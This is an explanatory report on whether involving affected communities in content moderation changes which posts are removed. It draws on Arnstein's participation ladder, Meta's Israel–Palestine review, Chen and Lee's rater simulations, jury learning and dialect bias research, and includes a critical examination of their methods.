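# Does involving affected communities change how moderation systems behave?

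## What it means to involve a community, and what would count as a change

Content moderation is deciding which posts an online platform removes, labels, demotes or leaves up. Software makes many of these decisions and people make the rest, usually under rules the platform's owner wrote. Some groups fare worse than others under these decisions. Speakers of a regional dialect may lose harmless posts because the software was trained on the standard language, and a religious minority may face abuse that the same software misses. An affected community is a group that bears a large share of a system's mistakes, or of the harm it misses.

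Users once had more say in moderation. In *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again*, Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci (2023) describe online spaces in the 1980s and early 1990s where members voted on new forums and developed their own ways to settle disputes. By the mid-1990s, a "customer service" model had taken over, in which professionals make the decisions and members have little input. They argue that a partial return to community decisions could help platforms whose rulings people across the political spectrum now attack as arbitrary or corrupt.

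Companies have since brought outsiders back into moderation by consulting civil society groups, inviting the public to comment on rules, paying people to label posts, and sometimes letting users decide cases. Participation here means any arrangement in which people outside the company supply views, labels, rules or decisions. To find out whether it changes how a moderation system behaves, one has to know where in the system the outsiders took part, what they could decide there, who they were, and what the company would have done without them.

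### Where outsiders can enter

A moderation system starts with rules. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's own experts set the policies, while regulators, outside experts and the Oversight Board, a body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, give feedback. Outsiders can comment on a draft rule or propose one, but they can adopt a rule only if the platform agrees to be bound by a vote.

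Next the company turns the rules into something that people and machines can apply. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Raters mark which example posts break the rules, and engineers train a classifier on those labels to predict whether new posts break them. Raters often disagree, so the choice of raters partly determines what the classifier removes. Someone also has to set the threshold, the score above which a post is removed. Lowering it catches more violations but also removes more permitted posts. An affected community can supply raters and could in principle have a say in setting the threshold.

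A newer approach avoids most of the labelling. The company writes its policy into a prompt, the text instructions that a large language model reads along with each post, and changes the policy by editing the prompt. Staff use labels mainly to check whether the prompt works, by comparing the model's decisions with human ones. This gives outsiders less opportunity to influence moderation, because their influence now depends on the wording of one text, and models are sensitive to wording. Palla and colleagues point out that replacing paragraphs with bullet points or changing the punctuation can shift a model's output.

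Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, add that a platform's prompt ranks below the instructions of the firm that built the model. They worry that policy staff will end up translating rules for the machine instead of for the community. Their argument is based on the design of these systems, without measurements from a platform, but it implies that a community can win a change in the published rule and see no change in removals. The use of language models for moderation is also spreading. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. By June, language models had replaced about half of the company's requests for human review, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

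The next step is enforcement, where the system acts on live posts. Users take part by reporting posts, and Meta gives some civil society organisations, its "Trusted Partners", a separate channel for urgent cases. On other platforms, users vote on cases or volunteers remove posts themselves. Local knowledge matters a lot at this step, even when the rules stay the same. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to review its conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that a worker in Meta's outsourced services had copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade. As a result, the hashtag #AlAqsa went onto a block list and disappeared from search results. People had been using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta began investigating when it received reports, and published an explanation the next day.

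Finally, outsiders can bring appeals and, on some platforms, hear them. An appeal corrects one case, but it changes the system's behaviour only if the company uses the result to revise its rules, labels or prompts. BSR found that when Meta wrongly removed posts in May 2021, the penalties on users' accounts stayed in place unless the users appealed.

### How much power each form gives

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted public involvement in American urban programmes by how far citizens could determine the result. The lowest two of her eight rungs are manipulation and therapy, which she did not count as participation. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she called tokenism, and the top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. The forms of involvement found in moderation match her rungs only roughly.

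| What the platform does | What outsiders control | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|
| Informs people of its rules | Nothing | Informing |
| Consults them | What they say; the company alone decides | Consultation |
| Pays them to label posts | Labels, on posts and under guidelines that the company chose | Any |
| Seats them on a user jury | The outcome of single cases | Partnership or delegated power, for cases only |
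| Holds a binding vote | Whatever is on the ballot | Delegated power |
| Leaves them to run the space | Rules, enforcement and appeals, within the owner's limits | Citizen control, in part |

Paid labelling is hard to classify. Arnstein saw the same problem with jobs in city programmes. Officials could hire poor residents to use their insight or to buy their silence, so employment could sit on any rung of her ladder of participation. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022), who warn against "participation washing" in *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, count labelling work as participation even though the workers have little power over its terms. A rater may influence thousands of removals through a classifier without any say over the rules, whereas someone who testifies at a public consultation may have a say on the rules without influencing anything.

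The bottom rows of the table have limits too. On Usenet, a discussion network that began in 1979, a proposal for a new forum needed at least three weeks of debate, a two-thirds majority and 100 more yes votes than no votes. The members of LambdaMOO, a virtual world made of text, had approved 44 petitions for lasting changes to it by 1996, including one that set up a process for mediating disputes. Users made real decisions in both cases, but as Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci point out, the people who ran the servers and the code kept technical control, and the votes took effect because those people chose to honour them. Reddit's volunteer moderators are in a similar position today. According to *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024), they can moderate as they see fit so long as they follow the company's four basic rules.

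A community's power also depends on which questions it is allowed to decide. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) sort projects by whether they consult people, include them, collaborate with them or let them own the process, and ask what is "on the table" in each project. For example, a jury may decide every case it receives but have no power to change a bad rule.

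### Who takes part

"Community" can refer to three groups: the people whom the system harms most, the platform's ordinary users, or a representative sample of the public. Delgado and colleagues explain that participatory design traditionally seeks out the people a decision will affect, often marginalised people in particular, while theorists of deliberation prefer a random sample that represents the whole population. Both choices are defensible, but they produce different panels. A group that makes up 2% of the population would fill about 20 places in a representative sample of 1,000, but a randomly drawn panel of 12 has an almost four in five chance of including none of its members.

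Most of the available studies involve ordinary users or samples of the public, so their results apply to affected communities only by inference. That inference is weakest where a minority and the majority disagree about what counts as abuse. Members of a minority also disagree among themselves. Arnstein conceded that her "have-nots" and "powerholders" both contained many factions, and a platform that consults one organisation has not consulted the whole community.

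### Three things that could change

Participation might change the rules. This is the easiest outcome to observe, because platforms publish at least some of their rules and readers can compare versions. But a new rule affects users only indirectly, through the labels, prompts and thresholds used to moderate posts.

Involving a community might change the error distribution, meaning how a moderation system's mistakes fall on different groups. These mistakes include over-removal (taking down posts that the rules allow) and under-removal (leaving up posts that the rules forbid).

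Suppose two groups, A and B, each write 1,000 posts, of which 100 break the rules and 900 do not. The system misses 20 of the 100 violations in each group. It also removes 54 of A's permitted posts (6%) and 162 of B's (18%). The platform then takes advice from members of B and adjusts its system, and nothing changes for A.

| | A, before and after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-removal | 54 of 900 (6%) | 162 of 900 (18%) | 81 of 900 (9%) |
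| Under-removal | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All errors | 74 | 182 | 111 |

Across both groups, errors fall from 256 to 185, a drop of 28%. The gap in over-removal narrows from 3:1 to 1.5:1. Whether B is better off is harder to judge. If B's members mostly read one another's posts, they also see most of the abuse that the system misses. The change then spares them 81 wrongful removals but exposes them to 10 more abusive posts, or about eight fewer removals for each extra abusive post. A member who thinks one abusive post does more damage than eight wrongful removals will say the change made things worse, while a journalist who kept losing posts may well say it made things better.

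A platform could also produce the same figures by just raising the threshold for B's posts, which requires no understanding of B. If the advice had taught the system to tell B's slang from real abuse, both kinds of error could have fallen.

None of this shows in an average. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's AI systems often remove posts they should not, and have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems make on average 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. Both accounts can be true, just as total errors can fall by 28 percent while missed violations for B rise by half.

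Real figures by group are scarce. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services missed veiled hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. One group can therefore suffer both errors. In Meta's data for May 2021, BSR found more over-removal of Arabic content per user, and signs of more under-removal of Hebrew content, partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew. But BSR could not have filled in a table like the one above, because Meta did not measure missed violations and nobody had established how much violating content there was in the area. Somebody would also have to judge which removals were mistakes, and members of B may disagree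 with the platform's raters.

The last outcome is legitimacy, which has two senses. Perceived legitimacy is people's acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even when they dislike the decision, and surveys can measure it. Normative legitimacy is whether the body deserves that acceptance by some standard, for instance that people can contest its decisions and that someone answers for them. Neumann and colleagues rely on this second sense when they argue that language models should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for a removal. Surveys can't establish normative legitimacy, because users may trust a panel that has no power or distrust a fair one that ruled against them.

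### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a platform consults a community in spring and changes a rule in autumn. The consultation may be the only reason for the change, or the company may have drafted the change the winter before. Nobody directly observes the counterfactual, which is what the rule, model or decision would have been without the community.

Meta's record of the Israel and Palestine review shows how hard it is to tell whether consultation changed moderation. BSR interviewed affected people on all sides and made 21 recommendations. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 of them as "fully implemented". According to a footnote, Meta was already doing four of the 16 before the review, so the review could have prompted only the other 12. The label "complete" also covers partial implementation. Meta declined to track hateful content separately for each targeted group, citing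 limited resources, so outsiders still cannot see whether under-removal has changed for any one group.

Researchers can estimate what would have happened without community input in a few ways. They can randomly assign people or posts to a process with community input or one without, which gives a clean comparison but usually in an artificial setting. They can also compare a group affected by a change with a similar group that was not. Failing that, they can look for drafts and dated commitments that show what the company intended before it heard from anyone.

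### A test for consultation theatre

Critics often say that platforms consult for show. To make this claim testable, we can define consultation theatre as consultation that could not have changed the decision but that the company presents as if it had. Testing for it means asking whether the input could have altered the decision and whether anyone can trace that it did.

Arnstein gives an example of each answer. In New Haven, officials drew up a grant proposal before calling 300 residents to a meeting. They asked for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic and told the residents that this was participation in planning. In Denver, planners wanted to offer consumer education to residents who were paying high prices at local shops. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and they and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions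 instead of classes. Denver's officials had only consulted residents, which Arnstein called a sham when done alone, yet the plan changed and the reason is on record. People's formal power is therefore a poor guide to whether they had an effect.

A company that listens to a community, disagrees and gives its reasons has not consulted it just for show. If the input could have mattered but left no trace, there is no proof either that it had influence or that the consultation was for show. Many real cases fall in between. In 2022, BSR suggested that Arabic posts might be reaching reviewers who did not know the dialect. Meta promised to study the feasibility of better routing, and in November 2024 it launched a system that sends posts to moderators likely to understand them. But Meta was already working on routing when BSR made its recommendation, which began with the word "Continue". The review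 may have sped up the system, kept it from being cut, or made no difference. Meta wrote that it expected fewer errors, but gave no error rates from before or after the launch.

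## Do affected groups judge posts differently, and would their judgments change what is removed?

Meta now sends Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. This helps only if those reviewers would judge some posts differently than other reviewers would. The same is true of recruiting raters from an affected community. If gay and straight raters would remove exactly the same posts, a platform gains nothing by replacing one group with the other.

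Researchers can test whether groups judge posts differently by showing the same posts to people from each group. The effect on removals is harder to measure because platforms rarely disclose who their raters are or how they combine the raters' votes. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) instead used the recorded judgments of 16,221 Americans to simulate platforms that relied on different mixtures of those judgments.

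### Who finds a post toxic, and who wants it gone

Most of this research asks people how "toxic" a comment is, meaning roughly how likely its rudeness or disrespect is to drive someone out of a discussion. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, collected the data that Chen and Lee later used. They paid 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. Other things being equal, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others. So if another rater had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an LGBTQ+ rater's chance would be about 41%. People who had been harassed also found more comments toxic, while people who regularly saw others being harassed found fewer,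 perhaps because they had got used to it.

Identity explains only part of the disagreement, since people in the same group evidently disagree a great deal too. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the cut-off score of Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Setting a separate cut-off for each demographic group improved its accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each person improved it by 86%.

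Kumar and colleagues chose comments for that survey by their Perspective toxicity scores, not by which groups they mentioned. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) chose comments many of which mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. They gave the same comments to three pools of raters, one of African American people, one of LGBTQ people, and one of people who were neither. Raters' identity made a statistically significant difference to their labels. The two minority pools also differed from each other, and Goyal and colleagues warn against treating minority raters as one category. The study may understate these differences because raters had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of the screening questions to join any pool. This would have excluded people with very different ideas of toxicity, although the screening left out ambiguous examples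 about the two groups.

Raters' beliefs also affect their judgments. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist than other raters did. They were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A platform that relied on such raters would miss abuse against Black users and remove their ordinary posts. Recruiting raters by race changes the mix of beliefs in a pool only to the extent that beliefs correlate with race.

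Kumar's participants also said whether each comment they rated should be removed, and Chen and Lee analysed those answers. After excluding people with missing details, and nonbinary people because there were too few to simulate, they had 102,463 comments with about five ratings each. Raters had scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, then answered that it should be allowed, should be removed, or that it depended on the context. Chen and Lee counted only "should be removed" as a vote for removal. They compared people who had judged the same comment and adjusted for age, education and politics.

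Women had a 0.33 probability of wanting a comment removed, compared with 0.30 for men. The probability was 0.33 for lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) raters and 0.31 for everyone else. The gaps by race were larger, with probabilities of 0.39 for Asian raters, 0.35 for Black raters and 0.33 for Hispanic raters, all higher than for White raters. Chen and Lee may have swapped the Asian and Black probabilities, because the regression behind them has a much larger coefficient for Black raters (0.465) than for Asian raters (0.289), but both groups wanted more removal than White raters either way.

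These probabilities apply to disputed comments. The raters all agreed on more than half of the comments, and those comments can't be used to measure differences between raters. Across the whole dataset, only 15% of votes were for removal.

Groups that rated comments as more toxic were not always more likely to want them removed. Women scored comments as very slightly less toxic than men did, yet more often wanted them removed. LGB raters gave toxicity scores about 0.28 points higher than other raters on the five-point scale. But among raters who gave a comment the same score, LGB raters' odds of wanting it removed were almost a third lower.

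### Simulating a platform

Chen and Lee then simulated what would happen to the comments if a different mix of people made the decisions.

1. Choose a mixture, such as 70% men. Weight the raters so that a random draw will produce it while age, race and education stay as they are in the US population.
2. Draw a pool of 20 raters and collect every comment that any of them had rated, which comes to roughly 600.
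3. For each comment, pick at random one pool member who had rated it. If that person voted for removal, take the comment down.
4. For each group of users, compare the average toxicity that the group's raters saw in all the comments with the average they saw in the comments left up. The percentage fall is the group's "protection". If women's average goes from 1.0 to 0.8, their protection is 20%.
5. Repeat this 2,000 times with new pools and average the results.

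Women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12% as the pool of raters went from 10% to 90% male. When most raters were not LGB, LGB users had about 10% protection and other users 18%. The two groups had equal protection only when about 40% of raters were LGB. Black users' protection reached nearly 30% when most raters were Black, but with almost any other mix of raters they had the least protection of the four racial groups.

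Chen and Lee also tested four more realistic pools, since no platform uses a pool that is 90% one group. They modelled one on the US population and another on Reddit's moderators, three quarters of whom are men. The other two came from a new survey of 1,161 people, of whom 230 said they had done some moderation and 931 said they had not. Men had more protection than women with the Reddit pool (15.0% against 12.1%), but less with the US population pool (14.9% against 17.5%). Black users had the least protection of any racial group in all four pools, at 10.6% to 13.5%. LGB users had 9.3% to 11.4%, against 14% to 18% for everyone else, although 22% of the people with moderation experience were LGB, compared with 6% of the population.

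Platforms often ask several people about a post and follow the majority. When Chen and Lee simulated majority votes among five people drawn from a pool, LGB users fared worse than other users until the pool was about 70% LGB, and Black users fared worse than White users until it was about 60% Black.

### Why a minority needs more than its share

A simple calculation shows why a vote can work against a minority that has its fair share of seats. Take a kind of abusive post that members of a minority would remove with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.3. Suppose the minority makes up 13% of the raters. If one rater chosen at random decides, the probability of removal is

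0.13 × 0.8 + 0.87 × 0.3 = 0.365.

The minority has moved the result a little, from 0.3 to 0.365, in proportion to its numbers. Now let five raters vote, each drawn at random, and remove the post if at least three agree. With *p* as the probability that any one of them votes for removal, the post comes down with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵,

where the terms cover three, four and five votes for removal. For *p* = 0.365 this gives 0.26. That is lower than 0.3, the figure for a single rater from a pool with no minority members at all. Against a majority of five without any minority members, which would remove the post with probability 0.16, the minority has still gained something. But the voting rule has cost it more than its presence has won.

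| Rule for removing the post | Minority is 13% of raters | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 0.365 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| At least 11 of 20 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Any 1 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A majority vote exaggerates whichever way the pool already leans, and a larger panel exaggerates it more. Removal becomes more likely than not only once *p* passes one half, which here happens when the minority exceeds 40% of the pool. If everyone else would remove the post with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, the minority would have to exceed 57%. (The 40% in this example matches Chen and Lee's figure for LGB users by coincidence, since they were measuring equal protection between groups.)

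The same thing happens in software when engineers train a classifier on the majority label for each post. The minority's votes count toward the label, but the engineers then discard the record of who disagreed. As an alternative, Chen and Lee point to jury learning, which lets engineers specify whose judgments a classifier should copy. Community Notes on X, another alternative, looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

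A platform could also remove a post whenever any one of five raters objects. This rule would remove the abusive post nine times in ten, even with a 13% minority, but it would also remove many other posts.

### How far to trust the simulation

The arithmetic holds for any two groups that disagree, but whether real groups disagree enough to produce the gaps in the simulation depends on Chen and Lee's measurements, which have a flaw. Every rater gave both a toxicity score and a vote on removal. When the simulation picks a Black rater to decide on a comment, that person's vote determines whether the comment stays up, and their toxicity score also counts toward the Black group's average for the comment. The formulas in the supporting information do not exclude that score. People tend to vote to remove comments they find toxic, so a group will look better protected whenever its own members decide.

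This would happen even if the groups were identical. If raters were split into two groups by coin toss, giving one group more seats in the pool would still raise its measured protection, because more of its scores would come from the people whose votes decided the comments.

The problem is worse for smaller groups. The published counts of ratings imply that about 59% of Black raters' scores were the only score from a Black rater for that comment. The figure is 50% for LGB raters, 78% for Asian raters, 87% for Hispanic raters and under 1% for White raters. So the "group's view" of a comment is often one person's view, and that person may also have determined the outcome for that comment. A single score is also an unreliable measure of what a group thinks. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, the average of two scores came close to the average of ten for only 37% of comments.

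The simulations of majority voting are a partial check. Only about five people had rated each comment, so Chen and Lee trained a model to estimate how the others would have voted. Most of the people deciding on a comment in these simulations had never scored it, which weakens the link between votes and scores. Chen and Lee also simulated the single-rater rule this way, so the results of the two rules can be compared.

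Recorded and estimated votes give similar results for women, whose protection fell by 5.4 and 4.5 percentage points respectively between the general-population pool and the Reddit pool. The two methods give very different results for Hispanic users. With recorded votes, their protection fell from 26.6% in the general-population pool to about 15% in the others, but with estimated votes it fell by only 2.5 to 4.0 points. Self-scoring is a likely reason for the difference, because Hispanic raters are the group whose scores most often stand alone. By a rough calculation, Hispanic raters decided more than half of the comments that counted towards Hispanic users' protection in the general-population pool, and about one in six in the pool modelled on people with moderation experience.

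The estimated votes may also be partly affected by this problem. On the most toxic comments, the gaps between groups in the model's first estimates were only about half as large as in the recorded votes. Chen and Lee attributed this to the model's limited information about individuals' perceptions, and adjusted each group's estimated votes to follow that group's own toxicity scores more closely. But the recorded pattern they adjusted towards comes from people whose votes and scores were already linked, so the adjustment may have brought back some of the inflation. They could settle the question by leaving out the deciding rater's score, or by shuffling the group labels and rerunning the simulation, but their robustness checks include neither test.

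Black and LGB users are still the least protected when votes are estimated, in all four realistic pools and under all seven voting rules. Chen and Lee read this as a structural disadvantage, in which other people fail to remove what these groups find toxic. They may be right, but their measure would probably show a gap even without such a disadvantage. It calculates protection as the drop in toxicity divided by the toxicity a group saw at the start, and Black and LGB raters saw the most. If moderation lowers every group's average by 0.15 points, a group that started at 1.0 has 15% protection and a group that started at 1.3 has less than 12%.

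According to the regressions, when a Black rater and a White rater both scored a comment "very toxic", the Black rater's odds of wanting it removed were about a third lower. LGB raters who gave that score had less than half the odds of other raters who did. Black and LGB raters were often willing to leave up comments that they found very toxic, but the simulation lowers their protection for each of those comments, treating it as a failure to act on their behalf. A more direct test would count the comments that most of a group's raters wanted removed but the pool left up. The data contain the votes needed for this, at least for comments that several members of a group rated.

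These findings may only partly carry over to a real platform. The raters gave their opinions of comments without seeing the surrounding conversations or having written rules to apply. A moderator has to decide whether a post breaks a particular rule, which is closer to the task that Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) set their lab participants in *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?*. Chen and Lee's raters agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance (0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Written rules and training would probably make raters agree more, so the make-up of the pool would matter less. Kumar and colleagues also deliberately oversampled comments that people were likely to disagree about. On an ordinary feed, where most posts are harmless, the same difference between raters would change a much smaller share of decisions.

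Chen and Lee say that they are not estimating any platform's results. Their finding that groups want different amounts of removal is well supported because it involves no simulation. The size of the effect on protection is much less certain, especially for the smallest groups.

### Posts a community wants left up

Chen and Lee measure only the toxicity that remains after moderation, so removing more comments nearly always improves the score. A pool that deleted everything except the blandest comments would score close to 100% for every group. The measure misses over-removal, which also affects members of the communities that moderation is meant to protect. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five commercial moderation services on seven datasets, including material from films and television. The services were more likely to flag speech related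 to nine identity groups than other speech.

Some of the posts at risk of removal are about racism itself. Chen and Lee cite a 2024 field study of real posts on a neighbourhood social network in which users described being the target of racism. Five widely used moderation systems, including large language models, flagged these posts as toxic disproportionately often, as did human users. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed viewed the community and their own place in it more negatively.

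The same voting arithmetic applies here. Suppose members of a minority would remove a post recounting racism with probability 0.1, and everyone else with probability 0.4. The table compares this post with the abusive post from the earlier example, which the minority would remove with probability 0.8 and everyone else with probability 0.3.

| Rule and share of minority raters | Abuse comes down | Account of racism comes down |
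|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5, minority 13% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| At least 3 of 5, minority 40% | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Any 1 of 5, minority 13% | 0.90 | 0.89 |

When minority raters hold 13% of the seats and a majority vote decides, the platform is as likely to remove a post describing racism as an abusive one. Acting on any single objection removes nearly all the abuse, but also nearly all the posts describing it. Only the larger share of minority raters reduces both errors, because those raters can tell the two kinds of post apart. The single-objection rule would rank first on Chen and Lee's measure, since it removes the most abuse. To know whether involving a community had helped, a platform would need to count both the abusive posts and the posts describing racism that it removed.

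The neighbourhood network study also tested reworded guidelines, which made people across the political spectrum less likely to flag accounts of racism. Suppose a rewording cut the majority's probability of removing such a post from 0.4 to 0.2. A panel of five with a 13% minority would then remove it with probability 0.05, well below the 0.14 that came from tripling the number of minority raters. The cut is invented, and the experiment measured what people flagged, not what a platform took down. Still, the comparison suggests that members of a community might achieve more by helping to write the guidelines than by adding a few more of their members as raters.

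The choice of moderation software also matters. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Neil Fasching and Lelkes tested seven AI systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems, which have since been superseded, treated hate speech inconsistently, especially when it concerned particular demographic groups. A company that switches models could therefore change which communities its mistakes affect without changing its rules or consulting anyone.

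Labellers drawn entirely from one community would still disagree about some words. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) used a labelling task and interviews to study slurs that the people they target have reclaimed. Members of the same community had different attitudes to the same word, depending on their family, culture and surroundings. A platform that hired five of them and followed the majority would sometimes delete a post that its author and two of the five thought acceptable.

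## Training classifiers on the judgments of the people targeted

When a platform uses raters from an affected community, it usually trains a classifier on their labels and rarely has them decide live cases. Ordinary training can discard most of what those raters added.

### How the minority's view gets lost

When engineers keep only the majority label for each post, they can remove almost all of a minority's view from the training data. Suppose 13% of raters belong to a minority whose members all find a certain insult toxic, and no other raters do. If five raters drawn at random label each post, about half of the posts containing the insult will receive at least one "toxic" label. But fewer than 2% will receive three or more, so about 98% of these posts will be labeled harmless in the training data, and the classifier will learn not to flag the insult.

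Keeping every label does not solve this by itself. A classifier that gives each post a single score minimises its squared error by predicting the average label. If the minority scores the insult 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else scores it 0, the average is 0.52. A platform that removes posts scoring 1 or more will leave it up.

Engineers may not notice the problem, because they usually test the classifier against majority labels too. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which a classifier scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score fell to 0.73 when the test also accounted for people outside the majority.

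### Models that keep the raters apart

The alternative is to predict what each person would say. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, describe two common designs. One gives every rater a separate output on a shared network, which becomes unwieldy when thousands of people have each labelled a few posts. The other represents each rater as a list of numbers, learned from that person's labels, and combines it with a similar list for the text:

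predicted score = *f*(post, rater).

Raters who label alike end up with similar lists, so the model can fill the gaps in one person's record from other people's.

Some models predict a group's answer instead. NUTMEG, a 2025 method in the survey, estimates a separate answer for each demographic subgroup. A platform that wanted the view of the group a post attacks would also have to identify that group, which is easy when the post names it but hard when the reference is only implied.

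Jury learning lets engineers wait until a classifier is in use to choose whose opinions count. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings to predict each rater's score from the text, who the rater is, and the rater's recorded characteristics, such as race, gender and politics. Whoever runs the classifier specifies a jury of, say, twelve people, four of them Black women. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages. A result of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

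Averaging scores can give a minority more influence than a majority vote would. If four of the twelve jurors would score a post 3 and the other eight would score it 0.2, the average is 1.13 and the post counts as toxic, whereas a majority vote would need seven jurors to call it toxic. With three such jurors, the average is 0.9 and the post stays up.

The jury can also change from post to post. Sample code in the paper reserves six seats for women when a tweet contains #MeToo and six for Black jurors when it contains #BLM.

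### What happened when moderators chose the jury

Gordon and colleagues first tested how well their model predicted individual raters' scores on 5,000 comments held out of training. They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on combined labels. The table gives the average difference between the predicted score and the rater's actual score, on the scale from 0 to 4.

| Raters | Ordinary classifier | Jury learning |
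|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Men | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The ordinary classifier's predictions were furthest from Black raters' opinions, and jury learning nearly closed that gap. These figures measure how closely each system matches raters' opinions, but they don't show how many permitted posts by Black users it would remove or how much abuse of Black users it would miss.

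Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to each fill the twelve seats of a jury for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the juries. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had among the dataset's raters, who were 74% White, and gave non-binary jurors 31.5 times their share. Ten moderators said they had favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more than usual.

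The 13.6% figure probably overstates how many decisions the choice of jury changed, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. When Gordon and colleagues predicted the average score of ten actual raters, the ordinary classifier was off by 0.41 points and jury learning by 0.27. The two models therefore give different predictions even for the same people, so some decisions would have flipped with the same jury. A cleaner test would run the jury model twice, once with the dataset's mix of raters and once with the moderators' mix.

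The paper also reports how many decisions were reversed, but not in which direction. Six moderators expected their juries to label more comments toxic. If they were right, the change may have protected some targets of abuse while adding to over-removal. Nobody established which of the reversed decisions had been mistakes. Some of the 18 moderators, including four non-binary people, belonged to groups that gained seats. But each moderator filled a jury alone, and no affected community decided how many seats it should get.

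### Dissenters are harder to predict

Later tests suggest that models of individual raters are least accurate for the people whose views majority voting discards. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 sets of ratings, covering hate speech as well as matters such as politeness and sentiment. For each rater, they calculated how often other people rated the same texts differently. The more a person disagreed with others, the worse the algorithms predicted that person's ratings.

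Some of those dissenters may have been careless. Someone who clicks at random will disagree with everyone and be impossible to predict, but their answers don't express a minority viewpoint. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which raters contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. Lowmanstone and colleagues' measure can't separate random answers from settled, unpopular opinions.

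The researchers had also expected the algorithms to be less accurate for people who supplied fewer ratings, but found no statistically significant link. Paying the same few members of a community for many more ratings may therefore do little to improve predictions of their views. This evidence is indirect, because the study compared people who happened to supply different numbers of ratings and did not ask anyone for more.

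This result can be true alongside jury learning's nearly equal errors across racial groups, though the two seem to conflict. A model may predict Black raters' judgments well on average but poorly for those who disagree with most others.

### Dialect and over-removal

Research on African American English comes closer to measuring wrongful removals. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) examined classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data. In all five cases, the classifiers tended to label tweets in African American English abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American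 English. This gap in flagging equals a gap in over-removal only if both sets of tweets contained the same amount of real abuse.

Classifiers' mistakes on African American English posts are partly due to the labels in their datasets. When Sap and colleagues told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters became significantly less likely to call it offensive. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) attributes 35.3% of its system's mistakes on African American English posts to wrong labels.

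None of these studies tested whether having speakers of the dialect label the posts would reduce wrongful flags. Researchers could test this by having speakers relabel the same posts, retraining the same classifier and counting the wrongful flags before and after. The result is hard to predict because, in Kumar's data, Black raters wanted more comments removed than White raters did. A classifier that gave Black raters' judgments more weight might remove more posts overall, including some in African American English, unless those raters also recognised harmless uses that other raters misread.

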